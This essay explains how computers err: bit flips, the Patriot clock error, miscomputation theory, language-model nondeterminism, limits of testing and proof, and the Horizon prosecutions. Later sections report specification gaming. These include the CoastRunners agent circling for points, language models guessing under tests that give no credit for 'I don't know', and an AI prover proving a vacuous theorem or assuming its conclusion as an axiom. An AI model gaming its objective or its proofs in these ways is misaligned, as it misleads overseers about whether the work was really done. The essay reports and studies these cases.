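A disturbance larger than the margin can cause an error. For example, a fast particle from space can leave enough charge in a memory cell to turn a stored 0 into a 1. The size of the error depends on which bit flips. In a 16-bit whole number, flipping the last bit changes the value by 1, and flipping the first changes it by 32,768.

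A flipped bit may have caused a JetBlue Airbus A320 to pitch nose-down suddenly in smooth air on 30 October 2025, during a flight from Cancún to Newark. The autopilot recovered and the aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 22 people had minor injuries, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*. The SIDC, a Belgian centre that monitors the sun, says in *Single Event Upset* that a particle most likely flipped the bit. Airbus (2025) said that intense solar radiation might corrupt flight-control data, and it recalled about 6,000 aircraft for new software or hardware.

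However, Visual Approach's *A320 groundings there was no solar flare* points out that the sun was abnormally quiet that day. This is good evidence against a solar storm but weak evidence against a bit flip, because particles from outside the solar system also reach aircraft on quiet days.

Engineers can protect against bit flips by storing extra copies or taking the majority result from several computers, on the same principle as sending a digit three times. This doesn't help with errors of conclusion, since three computers running the same faulty program will normally give the same wrong answer.

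### Errors above the hardware

Even when the hardware works, errors can come from the way the computer represents numbers, from the program, from the input, or from the assumptions about the world that the system relies on.

A computer stores a limited number of digits. In binary, the digits of 1/10 never end, just as those of 1/3 never end in decimal, so the computer has to cut them off or round them. In Python and many other programming languages, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out as 0.30000000000000004.

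A machine that follows its instructions exactly can be wrong because the instructions contain a mistake. In December 2007 an update to the online game *EVE Online* deleted boot.ini, a file Windows needed in order to start. The programmers had meant to delete a game file with the same name, but their instruction pointed to the wrong folder. The players' computers carried out the instruction exactly. Programmers can't foresee everything that follows from the instructions they write. Turing said that machines often surprised him because he was hurried and slipshod in working out what they would do. He thought philosophers overlooked such surprises because they assumed that a mind sees all the consequences of a fact as soon as it learns the fact.

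A machine that follows its instructions exactly can be wrong because its input is wrong. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 after one program supplied thruster figures in pound-force seconds and another read them as newton-seconds. A pound-force second is about 4.45 newton-seconds, so the navigators' software underestimated the effect of each firing by that factor, even though its arithmetic was correct.

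**The picture of the world.** Buda, Manganini and Primiero (2025), in *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations*, discuss a program that had learned from photographs to tell wolves from dogs. Many of the wolves in its training photographs were standing in snow, and it had learned to judge by the background. It could therefore be right about a wolf for a bad reason, which Buda and colleagues call an error of justification. With a dog in the snow, the same rule would probably lead to a wrong answer, which they call an error of prediction. Nobody had made a programming mistake. The training procedure found a rule that fitted the photographs, as its designers intended. (Designers can also give a system an objective that leaves out something they want.)

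These errors may look alike to a user, but they need different repairs. A new computer would not have helped the *EVE Online* players if they had then installed the same update.

### A third of a second at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot missile battery was there to intercept Scuds, but it didn't fire. The US General Accounting Office, which audited government agencies for Congress, investigated. Its report, *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), explains that the battery's computer was searching for the Scud in the wrong part of the sky.

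When a Patriot's radar detected an object that might be a Scud, the computer used the object's velocity and the time of the last detection to predict its next position. It then marked out an area around that position, called the range gate, and ignored everything outside it. If the object appeared inside the gate, the computer confirmed it as a Scud and tracked it.

The system's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers: 32, 33, 34 and so on. To make a prediction, the computer had to convert the count into seconds, which meant multiplying it by 0.1. In binary, that number is

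0.000110011001100110011001100…,

with 0011 repeating for ever. The computer's registers held only 24 bits. If 23 of them came after the point, the stored value was

838,860 / 8,388,608 ≈ 0.0999999046,

because the exact numerator, 838,860.8, had lost its last 0.8. The computer's tenth of a second was therefore too short by about 0.000000095 seconds. There are 3,600,000 tenths of a second in 100 hours, so by then the error had grown to

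3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds.

This agrees with GAO's figures:

| Hours of continuous running | Error in the time (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours, the target was outside the gate. The shifts in the table assume a missile travelling at about 2,000 metres per second. At the speed GAO gives for a Scud, 3,750 miles per hour, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres, which would still put the target far outside the gate.

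Rounding the stored number up to 838,861 would have cut the error by three quarters. The error after 100 hours would then have equaled the actual error after 25 hours, so the battery would still have missed the Scud.

A slow clock doesn't have to ruin a prediction, because the errors in two readings taken moments apart almost cancel out when the computer subtracts one from the other. The computer scientist Robert Skeel explained in 1992 that they didn't cancel here because programmers had added a more accurate conversion to only some parts of the software. This partial improvement made the system worse because the computer was now comparing an accurate time with a slow one.

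The designers had expected the Patriot to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft flying at up to twice the speed of sound, and to move every few hours so the enemy couldn't find it. The error was tiny for that job. In the Gulf, the army used it against missiles flying at five times the speed of sound and left the batteries running in fixed positions.

Two weeks before the attack, on 11 February, the army received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. A Patriot can't track a Scud once the shift reaches 50 per cent. Since the shift grows in proportion to time, the limit was

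8 × 50/20 = 20 hours.

Army officials didn't do this calculation because they assumed nobody ran a battery for so long. They released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but didn't say how many hours that meant. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours when the Scud arrived, and the corrected software reached it the next day. Restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock to zero.

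Every step of the computer's calculation was deterministic, so a second battery with the same software and running time would have made the same error. People could have supplied any missing fact. The crew could tell how long the battery had been on, and the officials had the data to work out the limit, but nobody combined the two.

### Whose error is it?

If the Patriot's designers required accuracy for only a few hours at a time, the computer met its specification and still got the Scud's position wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether to call this an error by the computer.

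One difficulty is that a machine's physical behaviour doesn't determine which function people meant it to compute. Consider a component that sends out a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high:

| First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| high | high | high |
| high | low | low |
| low | high | low |
| low | low | low |

A component that outputs a high voltage only when both inputs are high is an AND gate if high means "true". If low means "true", the same component is an OR gate, because its output is low when at least one input is low. Someone who measured the voltages could not tell which gate the manufacturer intended.

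Saul Kripke argued in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) that physical machines are finite and can break down, so what a machine does never matches addition perfectly. We can call it a faulty adding machine only by appealing to what its designer intended.

Suppose a car's mileage counter has a worn tooth that makes it skip from 5 to 7. Its owner calls this a fault because she knows the counter is for counting miles. But the mechanism could also be described as a device for counting in an unusual way, and that device would be working perfectly. More tosses would help show whether a coin is two-headed, but watching the counter for longer doesn't help, because the skip fits both descriptions.

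The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini holds that a good theory of computing must explain how a machine can miscompute, which means failing to carry out the procedure it is supposed to follow and give the correct output. As Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, reports, Piccinini recognises miscomputations of five kinds:

- The design doesn't do what the designer intended.
- The manufactured machine doesn't match the blueprint.
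- The machine doesn't work as its makers actually built it to.
- Someone has programmed it incorrectly.
- Someone is using it incorrectly.

In *Miscomputation* (2013), Fresco and Primiero classify errors by what went wrong and at what stage. In Buda and colleagues' summary of the scheme, mistakes are conceptual errors, such as an engineer misunderstanding what the client wants. Failures are material errors, such as an algorithm that implements a requirement badly. Slips are errors in the grammar or meaning of the code. Operational malfunctions are hardware faults while the program runs. Fresco and Primiero count design errors as miscomputations but attribute them to people. In their view, a computing system itself can make only errors of functioning.

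Under Piccinini's list, we could say that the Patriot's computer miscomputed, because it didn't do what its designers intended. Fresco and Primiero could agree, but would add that the people who designed and programmed it made the error.

Dewhurst thinks the computer didn't miscompute and that no computer ever does. A computer transforms digits according to the rule built into its physical structure, and it has no access to anyone's intentions. Suppose wear makes an AND gate so sensitive that it behaves as an OR gate. Dewhurst agrees that the gate has malfunctioned but says it is now computing OR correctly. If a computer catches fire and stops, it is no longer computing, so it isn't miscomputing either.

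This avoids blaming a machine for its instructions, but it also means that every running computer computes correctly. An engineer who tests an AND gate wants to know whether it still computes AND. The philosopher Chris Tucker offers a better answer to her question. He distinguishes a machine's proper function, what it is supposed to do, from its actual function, what it does, and says that a machine miscomputes when the two differ. Dewhurst accepts that such mismatches explain what people usually call miscomputation, so the disagreement is largely about whether to use that word.

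In *On malfunctioning software* (2015), Floridi, Fresco and Primiero argue that software, considered as a design rather than a particular copy, can't fail to do what it is supposed to do, although it can have unwanted side effects. On this view, if a program does the wrong thing and the hardware is sound, the design must be at fault. Buda and colleagues describe a later objection that this blames software engineers for things outside their control. In the *EVE Online* case, the critics suggested that Windows should have refused to delete a file it needed. Buda and colleagues point out that this only moves the blame to other software engineers.

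Systems that learn from data make the question harder, because nobody writes down the rule they end up following. Buda and colleagues say that a trained model has no functional specification of its own. The wolf program's rule about snow succeeds on its training photographs, so we can call it wrong only by judging it against what its users want to know, a standard that nobody put into the program.

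### Why language models give different answers to the same question

A language model often gives different answers to the same question, even though it runs on deterministic machines. One reason is that its designers had it choose words partly at random. At each step, the model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A procedure called a decoder then picks a token using a pseudo-random number, which a formula generates from a starting value called a seed.

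Suppose the next word might be "Tuesday" with probability 0.6, "Wednesday" with 0.3 or "Friday" with 0.1. The decoder could pick "Tuesday" if the pseudo-random number is below 0.6, "Wednesday" if it is between 0.6 and 0.9, and "Friday" if it is higher. A seed that produces 0.71 leads to "Wednesday" every time. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, write the output as

Y = D(P, R),

where P stands for the model's probabilities, R for the state of the random-number generator and D for the decoder. If P and R are the same, Y is the same.

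Users can often switch off the random choice by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the decoder always pick the most probable token, but the answers still vary. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports a test in which a model with 235 billion parameters received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the date of Feynman's birth. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

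A computer can follow its instructions exactly and still get a sum wrong because it keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after each step. The order in which it adds numbers can therefore change the result. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

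Thinking Machines Lab shows that repeating one large multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip, the kind that runs most AI models, gives exactly the same result every time. The order therefore doesn't vary mainly because thousands of calculations run at once and finish unpredictably, although programmers often assume it does.

To save time, the server processes several users' requests in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The software divides up its sums differently for batches of different sizes, so the same request can get different answers. The server is still deterministic, because it would give the same answers if it received exactly the same batches again. But each user sees only their own request, so the rest of the batch is missing data.

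The resulting differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens are almost tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small model on the same text alone and in a batch of 32. The top token changed at only 62 of 32,640 steps, always where the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart. When they stored numbers with more digits, the top token never changed. But one different token changes the context for every later token. In their tests on school maths problems, 53.8 per cent of the written answers differed in at least one place between the two batch sizes.

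Thinking Machines Lab removed the variation by rewriting the software so that it always adds in the same order, whatever the size of the batch. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. In a separate speed test, the fastest rewritten version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reasonably calls exact repeatability a tractable engineering problem.

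Repeating the model's calculation exactly doesn't guarantee that a whole service will behave the same way tomorrow. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that a company may replace a model without announcing it and keep the same name. Hydari and Iqbal add that fixing the seed doesn't keep a web page or a database from changing. If an AI agent handling a refund looks up the customer's account on two different days, it may be working from different data each time.

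### Repeatable errors

Removing the variation doesn't make the answers true. The differing answers about Feynman's birthplace were all correct, since Queens is part of New York City. But DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. Without the variation, it would have given the same date every time, and that date would almost certainly have been wrong.

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 to a wrong answer and 0.4 to the right one, and that each answer is a single token. If the decoder samples according to these probabilities, the model is right 40 per cent of the time. At temperature zero the decoder always picks the more probable answer, so the model is never right. If the probabilities are swapped, temperature zero raises the model's accuracy from 60 to 100 per cent. Consistency therefore makes the model more accurate on questions where the right answer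 is already the more probable one, and less accurate on the others.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that training a model to be more consistent can make it less accurate. They first rewarded a model for raising the correct token's score above those of its rivals. This made the model less stable, because raising a correct token from third or seventh place often left it almost level with the top-scoring token. They then rewarded a wide gap between the model's top two tokens, whether or not either was correct. The share of maths answers that differed between batch sizes fell from 53.8 to 38.1 per cent, but accuracy also fell, by between 1.3 and 2.9 percentage points.

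Repeatability still helps engineers, because they can reproduce an error exactly and change one thing at a time to see which change removes it. But users lose a warning sign, since getting three different dates for one birthday is a good reason to think that the model lacks the information. With a fully repeatable system, users would have to change the seed or the wording to check whether the answer is stable.

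## Can proof or testing show that a computer is right?

Running a program twice can show that it is repeatable. To find out whether it is right, engineers usually test it on inputs whose correct output they already know. If the program fails a test, something is wrong, although the mistake may be in the test. Passing shows only that the program gave the right output for that input on that occasion.

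### Why nobody can test everything

Suppose a program adds two 64-bit whole numbers. There are 2⁶⁴ × 2⁶⁴ = 2¹²⁸ possible pairs, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A computer that tested a billion pairs a second would need about 10²² years, which is hundreds of billions of times the age of the universe. Most programs are harder to test, because their behaviour also depends on the date, the files on the disk and what the user did earlier.

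Testers therefore try a sample of inputs and infer that the program works on the rest, which is induction. If the program fails on a share p of inputs, the chance that n randomly chosen tests all pass is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

In 1994, the mathematician Thomas Nicely noticed that Intel's Pentium chip sometimes got divisions wrong, because a table stored in the chip lacked some entries. Intel estimated that the fault affected about one in 9 billion random pairs of numbers, so a million random tests would have had about a one in 9,000 chance of finding it. Nicely came across it because his research on prime numbers required an enormous number of divisions.

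To be 95 per cent confident that a program fails on fewer than one input in a billion, testers need about three billion random tests without a failure. The tests also have to resemble real use. The Patriot missile system's clock error grew the longer its computer ran, so testers who restarted the computer every few hours could have tested it indefinitely without seeing the system lose track of a Scud because of the error.

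An answer is sometimes easier to check than the program that produced it. *Automation and Validation* (Cook, 2025) describes certificates, which let someone verify an answer with far less effort than it took to find. For example, anyone can confirm that 89 and 97 are factors of 8,633 by multiplying them, even if the program that found them has many bugs.

### Proving that a program sorts a list

Formal verification proves that a program meets its specification for every permitted input, instead of testing only a sample of them. According to *10 Misconceptions about Formal Methods*, engineers mostly use tools for this rather than writing the proofs themselves. Model checkers, for example, automatically explore the states a system can reach.

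Suppose a couple wants a program to sort their wedding guests alphabetically. The program starts a new list with the first guest. It then inserts the other guests one at a time, each just before the first name on the new list that comes later in the alphabet, or at the end if there isn't one.

The proof starts with a list of one name, which is in order. Now suppose the new list is in order and the program adds a name. None of the names in front of it come later in the alphabet, because the program would have stopped sooner if one did. All the names behind it do come later, because the list was already in order. So the list is still in order, and the same argument applies to the next name. This proof covers lists of every length, which no amount of testing could do.

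But "the output is in order" is a bad specification. A program that throws away the guest list and returns an empty list meets it perfectly, because an empty list doesn't contain two names in the wrong order. Here are some attempts to improve the specification, with the input Cole, Adams, Baker:

| Specification | An output that meets it |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | (nothing) |
| It is in order and as long as the input | Zola, Zola, Zola |
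| It is in order, as long as the input, and contains only names from the input | Cole, Cole, Cole |
| It is in order, and every name appears exactly as often as in the input | Adams, Baker, Cole |

A proof checker would accept correct proofs about all four, since each output meets its specification. To see that the first three are useless, someone has to know what the list is for.

Even the fourth specification leaves things out. A program could meet it by trying every arrangement of the names until it found one in order. With 20 guests there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements, so a computer trying a billion a second could take 77 years. The specification also doesn't settle whether Maria de Souza belongs under D or S, which the couple may not have thought about.

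### The moon over Greenland

On 5 October 1960, radar at an American warning station in Greenland detected the moon rising, and the station reported a large Soviet missile attack. The officers on duty doubted the report, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time.

In *The Limits of Correctness*, a paper for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) thought that proving the warning system correct would not have helped. The designers hadn't considered radar echoes from the moon, so the specification would presumably have left them out too. A program could then have met the specification and still mistaken the moon for missiles.

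Smith argued that computers act on the world through a model, a description that leaves some things out. Programmers write both the specification and the program in terms of the model. A proof can show that the two agree, but it can't show that the model fits the world. Smith therefore wanted computer scientists to call these results proofs of "relative consistency" instead of proofs of correctness.

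One reply to Smith's argument is that all engineers use simplified models, and most bridges stay up. Engineers have good evidence for these models because they have tested materials and watched thousands of bridges. The reply works less well for a system built to detect a nuclear attack, since nobody can test it on a real one. Smith's argument is best understood as a reason to ask what evidence supports the model, and that evidence has to come from outside the proof.

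### Fetzer and the physical machine

The philosopher James Fetzer made a related objection about the computer itself in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). A mathematician can prove what an algorithm does on an abstract machine, because that machine follows its axioms by definition. Running the program requires a physical machine to behave as those axioms describe, and only observation can provide evidence that it will. Fetzer concluded that no proof could guarantee what a running program does.

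An ordinary proof about a program assumes that a stored 0 stays a 0 until the program writes to it. In 2014 researchers showed that this assumption can fail in memory chips. A program could change data it had no permission to touch by repeatedly reading a nearby row of memory. This disturbed the electrical charge in the row that held the data and flipped some of its bits.

Ten computer scientists signed a furious letter calling Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They objected mainly that he had attacked a claim no serious researcher made, since everybody knew that mathematics couldn't guarantee how a physical object would behave. John Dobson and Brian Randell were more sympathetic. In a reply subtitled "public image and private reality", they suggested that outsiders had a more flattering idea of verification than the people who practised it.

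Fetzer was right that a proof can't guarantee what a physical computer will do, but this is a weak reason to give up on proofs. Chips are extremely reliable compared with programs, largely because of the noise margins described earlier. If most errors come from programming, a method that prevents programming errors is valuable even though it can't stop a particle from flipping a bit. How valuable it is depends on where errors turn up in verified software, which computer scientists have studied.

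### Bugs in verified software

A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions for a chip. For the 2011 paper *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Xuejun Yang and colleagues wrote a tool that generated random programs in the programming language C. They gave each program to several compilers. If the translated versions produced different results, at least one compiler had made a mistake.

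Over three years the researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown compiler bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its main stages preserve what a program does. The mistranslations they found there came from parts that the proof didn't cover. By early 2011 CompCert's developers had fixed these, and it was the only compiler in the study in which their testing tool could not find any more, after about six years of processor time.

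Random testing can't show that CompCert has no bugs left. But the same tool kept finding errors in far more widely used compilers, and the contrast with CompCert is strong evidence that the proof made a difference.

Pedro Fonseca and colleagues got a less flattering result in 2017 when they examined three verified distributed systems. These are programs that let several computers keep consistent records even if some of them fail. Through testing and reading the code, the researchers found 16 bugs, some of which could crash a server or give users wrong results:

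| Where the bug was | Number |
|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the verified part to the disk, the network or the user | 11 |
| The specification | 3 |
| The tools that checked the proof | 2 |

The first group came from false assumptions. In one system, for example, a crash while the program was saving its records could lose data, because the proof assumed that saving worked. Faults in the checking tools were rarer but more worrying, since they could make a tool approve an incorrect program.

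The researchers found no bugs in the protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate. Protocols are notoriously easy to get wrong, but the proofs covered them. So Smith and Fetzer were right about where errors would remain, and the people who wrote the proofs were right that proofs remove many others. A verified system therefore needs the most testing where it meets unverified code.

### When AI writes the proof

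An older objection to program verification is now much weaker. In 1979, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that verification was "bound to fail", according to Aktagon's *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (2026). They thought mathematicians trust a theorem because other mathematicians have read the proof, explained it to colleagues and used it. They argued that nobody would do this for a proof about a payroll program, because the proof would be extremely long and boring.

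A proof checker such as Lean can now check each step of a proof, so nobody has to read all 17 million lines of the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis to know that every step is valid. People do have to trust the checker, but it is much shorter than the proofs it checks, and thousands of people use it.

The other great obstacle to formal proof was the work it took. In 2005 Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk estimated that formalising one page of an undergraduate mathematics textbook took about a week. In December 2025, Cook still described formal proofs of correctness as extremely tedious and expensive. AI has changed this quickly. When OpenAI announced that it had settled a famous question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, it posted a Lean proof alongside the ordinary one, as Cook notes in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*. Proofs are also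 becoming more useful, because AI agents now write so much code that people often don't understand the programs they are responsible for.

Quinn Dougherty and Max von Hippel warned in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Proofs* (2026) that formal work can be sloppy. An AI model asked to verify a sorting program could prove that the program correctly sorts every list with fewer than zero names, which is true because there are no such lists. The model could also add an axiom that assumes what it has to prove. Auditors can detect the second trick by listing every axiom, as they did for the invariant subspace proof, but somebody has to read the theorem and think about it to catch the first.

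The danger is greater when one model writes the program, the specification and the proof. If the model wrongly uses nautical miles for running distances, it could make the same mistake in both the program and the specification, then correctly prove that the two match. A person who wrote the specification separately might catch the mistake, and a single test using the length of a marathon might reveal it.

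The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* distinguishes the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and physical reality, and says the gap between each pair is a substantial difficulty. Making proofs easier to produce mainly helps with the gap between specification and implementation. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* goes further and argues that nobody will get strong guarantees about how AI systems behave in the physical world. A supporter of formal methods replied that AI was likely to become much better at mathematics, which it has. But better mathematics would not have helped the designers of the warning station in Greenland, who had failed to consider the moon.

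### The Horizon prosecutions

In 1999 the British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system developed by Fujitsu, in its branches. The subpostmasters who ran the branches used Horizon to record cash, stamps and payments. If a branch held less money than Horizon calculated it should, the Post Office usually expected the subpostmaster to make up the difference.

Some of these shortfalls were not real. In 2015, a worker connected with a branch in Dalmellington, in Scotland, tried to record a transfer of £8,000 in cash. The screen didn't clear when she pressed Enter, so she kept pressing it, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times. It calculated that she should have £32,000, so she appeared to be £24,000 short. Fujitsu's staff could also change a branch's accounts remotely.

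The Post Office brought many of the prosecutions itself, and courts convicted more than 700 subpostmasters between 2000 and 2015, according to Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*. Seema Misra went to prison on her son's tenth birthday, while eight weeks pregnant. Lee Castleton went bankrupt after challenging the Post Office in a civil case. The Post Office knew that Horizon had bugs subpostmasters couldn't see, but it didn't tell the people it was prosecuting.

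In December 2019 a High Court judge, Mr Justice Fraser, concluded that software errors could have caused apparent shortfalls in branch accounts. The Court of Appeal began quashing convictions in 2021. Flinders reports in *UK government risks ‘perpetuating’ Post Office injustice through response to Capture appeals* that the government introduced a law in 2024 to overturn the rest, about 900 in all. That figure includes cases brought by other prosecutors.

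### The presumption that the computer was working

English courts have long presumed that a mechanical instrument was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. In 1984 Parliament made an exception for computers. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act, anyone who wanted to use a computer's records as evidence had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault hadn't affected the records.

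In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, concluded that section 69 "serves no useful purpose", as the Law Gazette reports. The Post Office had told the Commission it wanted the section removed. Parliament repealed it in 1999, and from 2000 courts went back to presuming that computers work. A defendant can rebut this presumption by producing evidence of a fault, and the prosecution then has to prove that the computer was reliable.

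There is a reasonable case for this rule. Almost every trial now involves text messages, emails, medical records or printouts from a government database, and usually nobody disputes that the computer stored them correctly. Baroness Levitt, a justice minister, told the House of Lords in February 2026 that restoring section 69 in full could bring the criminal courts to a standstill (transcript in Westminster Brief's *Victims and Courts Bill*, 2026). Mason, a critic of the rule, says in *The presumption that computers are reliable* that defendants in principle need little evidence to rebut the presumption.

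In practice, Fujitsu and the Post Office held the evidence. A subpostmaster could point to a shortfall and say she hadn't taken the money, but she couldn't inspect the software. According to Solicitors Journal, the barrister Paul Marshall argues that the Law Commission relied on the false beliefs that operators can usually see when a computer has made an error and that they cause most errors. The worker in Dalmellington could see that her screen had frozen, but many of Horizon's faults gave no visible sign.

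The presumption also rests on a statistical mistake. Suppose that a system covers 10,000 branches, and that in one year ten subpostmasters steal enough to cause a large shortfall, while the software wrongly reports one at ten other branches. The system is right about 9,990 of the 10,000 branches, so it seems very reliable. But prosecutors look only at the 20 branches with large shortfalls, where half of the subpostmasters are innocent. These figures are invented, but whatever the true ones were, the system's overall reliability couldn't show how often a shortfall on Horizon was real, which was the relevant question.

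It is less clear how much the presumption contributed to the convictions. Boing Boing's *Courts in UK may stop treating computer data as legally infallible* (2024) reports that nobody seems to have formally invoked it in the Horizon cases, though it still influenced them. Solicitors Journal says the Post Office successfully used it to get convictions. According to DIGIT, the government has blamed failures to examine and disclose evidence, and says a different presumption wouldn't have prevented them.

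An earlier group of cases supports the government on this point. In the 1990s some branches used a simpler accounting program called Capture. In 2024 forensic investigators found a "reasonable likelihood" that it had caused shortfalls. Patricia Owen was convicted of stealing £6,000 in 1998, when section 69 was still in force, so the section evidently didn't prevent her conviction. A witness who sincerely believes that a computer works can testify that it does. A rule requiring prosecutors to disclose the list of known bugs would probably have helped the subpostmasters more than a rule requiring prosecutors only to vouch for the system.

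### Attempts to change the rule

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for views on whether the presumption was still suitable. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) proposed to limit any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of fraud-detection software. The reform would not cover evidence that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs.

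This distinction is sensible, but the government misclassified breathalyser readings. A breathalyser measures a signal and uses software to turn it into a breath-alcohol reading, so a software error could lead a court to convict a sober driver.

The consultation closed in April 2025. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, responded that courts should no longer assume that computers work. It said prosecutors should demonstrate that a system works, through regular reviews and by disclosing the technical standards it meets. Probable Futures, a research project on AI in policing and justice, proposed three levels of scrutiny, with the burden of proof on the prosecution.

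In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have restored section 69. Baroness Levitt accepted that the presumption could create "an enormous obstacle for defendants" but said there was a much stronger case for a narrower change, covering convictions that depend solely or mainly on computer evidence. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment. When the bill returned in March, peers discussed addressing the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how courts run cases. One peer complained that this left in place the "absurdity" of treating computer evidence as reliable, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026).

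The bill became law that spring, apparently without changing the presumption. So a defendant in England or Wales who thinks a computer is wrong still has to find some evidence of a fault before the prosecution has to show that the computer was working.

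## Why does a system that pursues its stated goal look irrational?

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that a celebrated chess-playing machine had to be a fraud because it sometimes lost. He thought a real machine would be perfectly logical and so would never make a mistake. The machine was a fraud, with a man hidden inside, but by Poe's reasoning every real chess program that has ever lost a game would be a fraud too.

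Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, discussed Poe's argument in *Must Machines Be Logical?*, a page of his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*. He thought it reflected the common mistake of expecting a machine to behave logically because its parts are logical. A programmer can describe illogical reasoning in logical terms. For example, a gambler who believes that luck always turns could write the rule "if the last three spins were red, bet on black." A computer could apply this rule without error, but the reasoning behind it would still be wrong.

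Logic doesn't determine which conclusions are worth drawing, as in the example of the database that deduced that Socrates was mortal. Minsky wrote that a logical system with no goal would endlessly produce pointless truths, such as "If 4 is 5, then pigs can fly." To be useful, a machine therefore needs a goal, and the people who give it one may state it badly.

### The boat that went in circles

If a system's stated objective leaves out something its designers want, the behaviour that best meets the objective can look senseless to them. In the best-known example, from about ten years ago, OpenAI trained an agent, a program that chooses its own actions, to play a boat-racing game called *CoastRunners*. The training method was reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course and none for making progress,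 but the researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* describes an agent that found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire and crashed into other boats, but it scored 20 per cent more on average than human players.

Circling earned the boat a higher score than racing under the measure OpenAI used in training, but it would look insane to anyone who thought the boat was trying to win the race. When a system scores well on its stated objective in a way its designers did not want, researchers call it specification gaming or reward hacking. Language models that guess because their tests give no credit for "I don't know" are a milder example.

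### How a partial specification helps and then harms

Suppose a care home has 100 hours of staff time a day to divide between cleaning (a hours) and keeping residents company (b hours). The managers value the result at

√a + √b,

so each extra hour of either is worth less than the one before. Cleaning is easier to measure, so they give their scheduling program a specification that counts only √a.

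| Cleaning | Company | Specified score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 4.5 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 8.9 | 13.4 |
| 99 | 1 | 9.9 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The specified score rises all the way down the table, but the true value rises only until the hours are equal. Moving the last hour from company to cleaning adds 0.05 to the value of the cleaning and takes a full point of company from the residents.

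Managers who checked the program before it reached 50 hours would have found the home improving, and might reasonably have concluded that the specification worked. A worse program that got stuck at 50 hours would have served them better than one that found the highest score.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a system whose stated goal mentions only some of the attributes of the world that people care about. People always want more of each attribute, but limited resources force trade-offs. The system keeps changing the world until its specified score approaches the highest possible value. The paper proves that if the world settles into a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends up at its minimum.

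That need not be a disaster. For the true value to fall below any level you care to name, the theorem requires two further conditions:

- Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or worse than that level. In mathematical terms, the set of states that are both possible and at least that good must be compact, whatever the level.
- At least one unmentioned attribute must be able to fall far enough.

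The care home shows why both conditions matter. If the managers valued a + b instead of √a + √b, every way of dividing the 100 hours would be equally good, so the program would do no harm. With the square roots, the program does harm, but the harm is limited because nobody can spend less than zero hours with the residents. Unlimited harm requires something that can keep getting worse, such as a debt.

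Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example has the same limit. A website's value is the sum of its advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of its content and the well-being of its community, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. If it starts with 5 of each, the total is 20. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the others, for a total of 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say the example meets the theorem's conditions, but the final total can't get any worse. They assume that reducing an attribute always frees resources, but with squares, reducing it below zero uses more resources.

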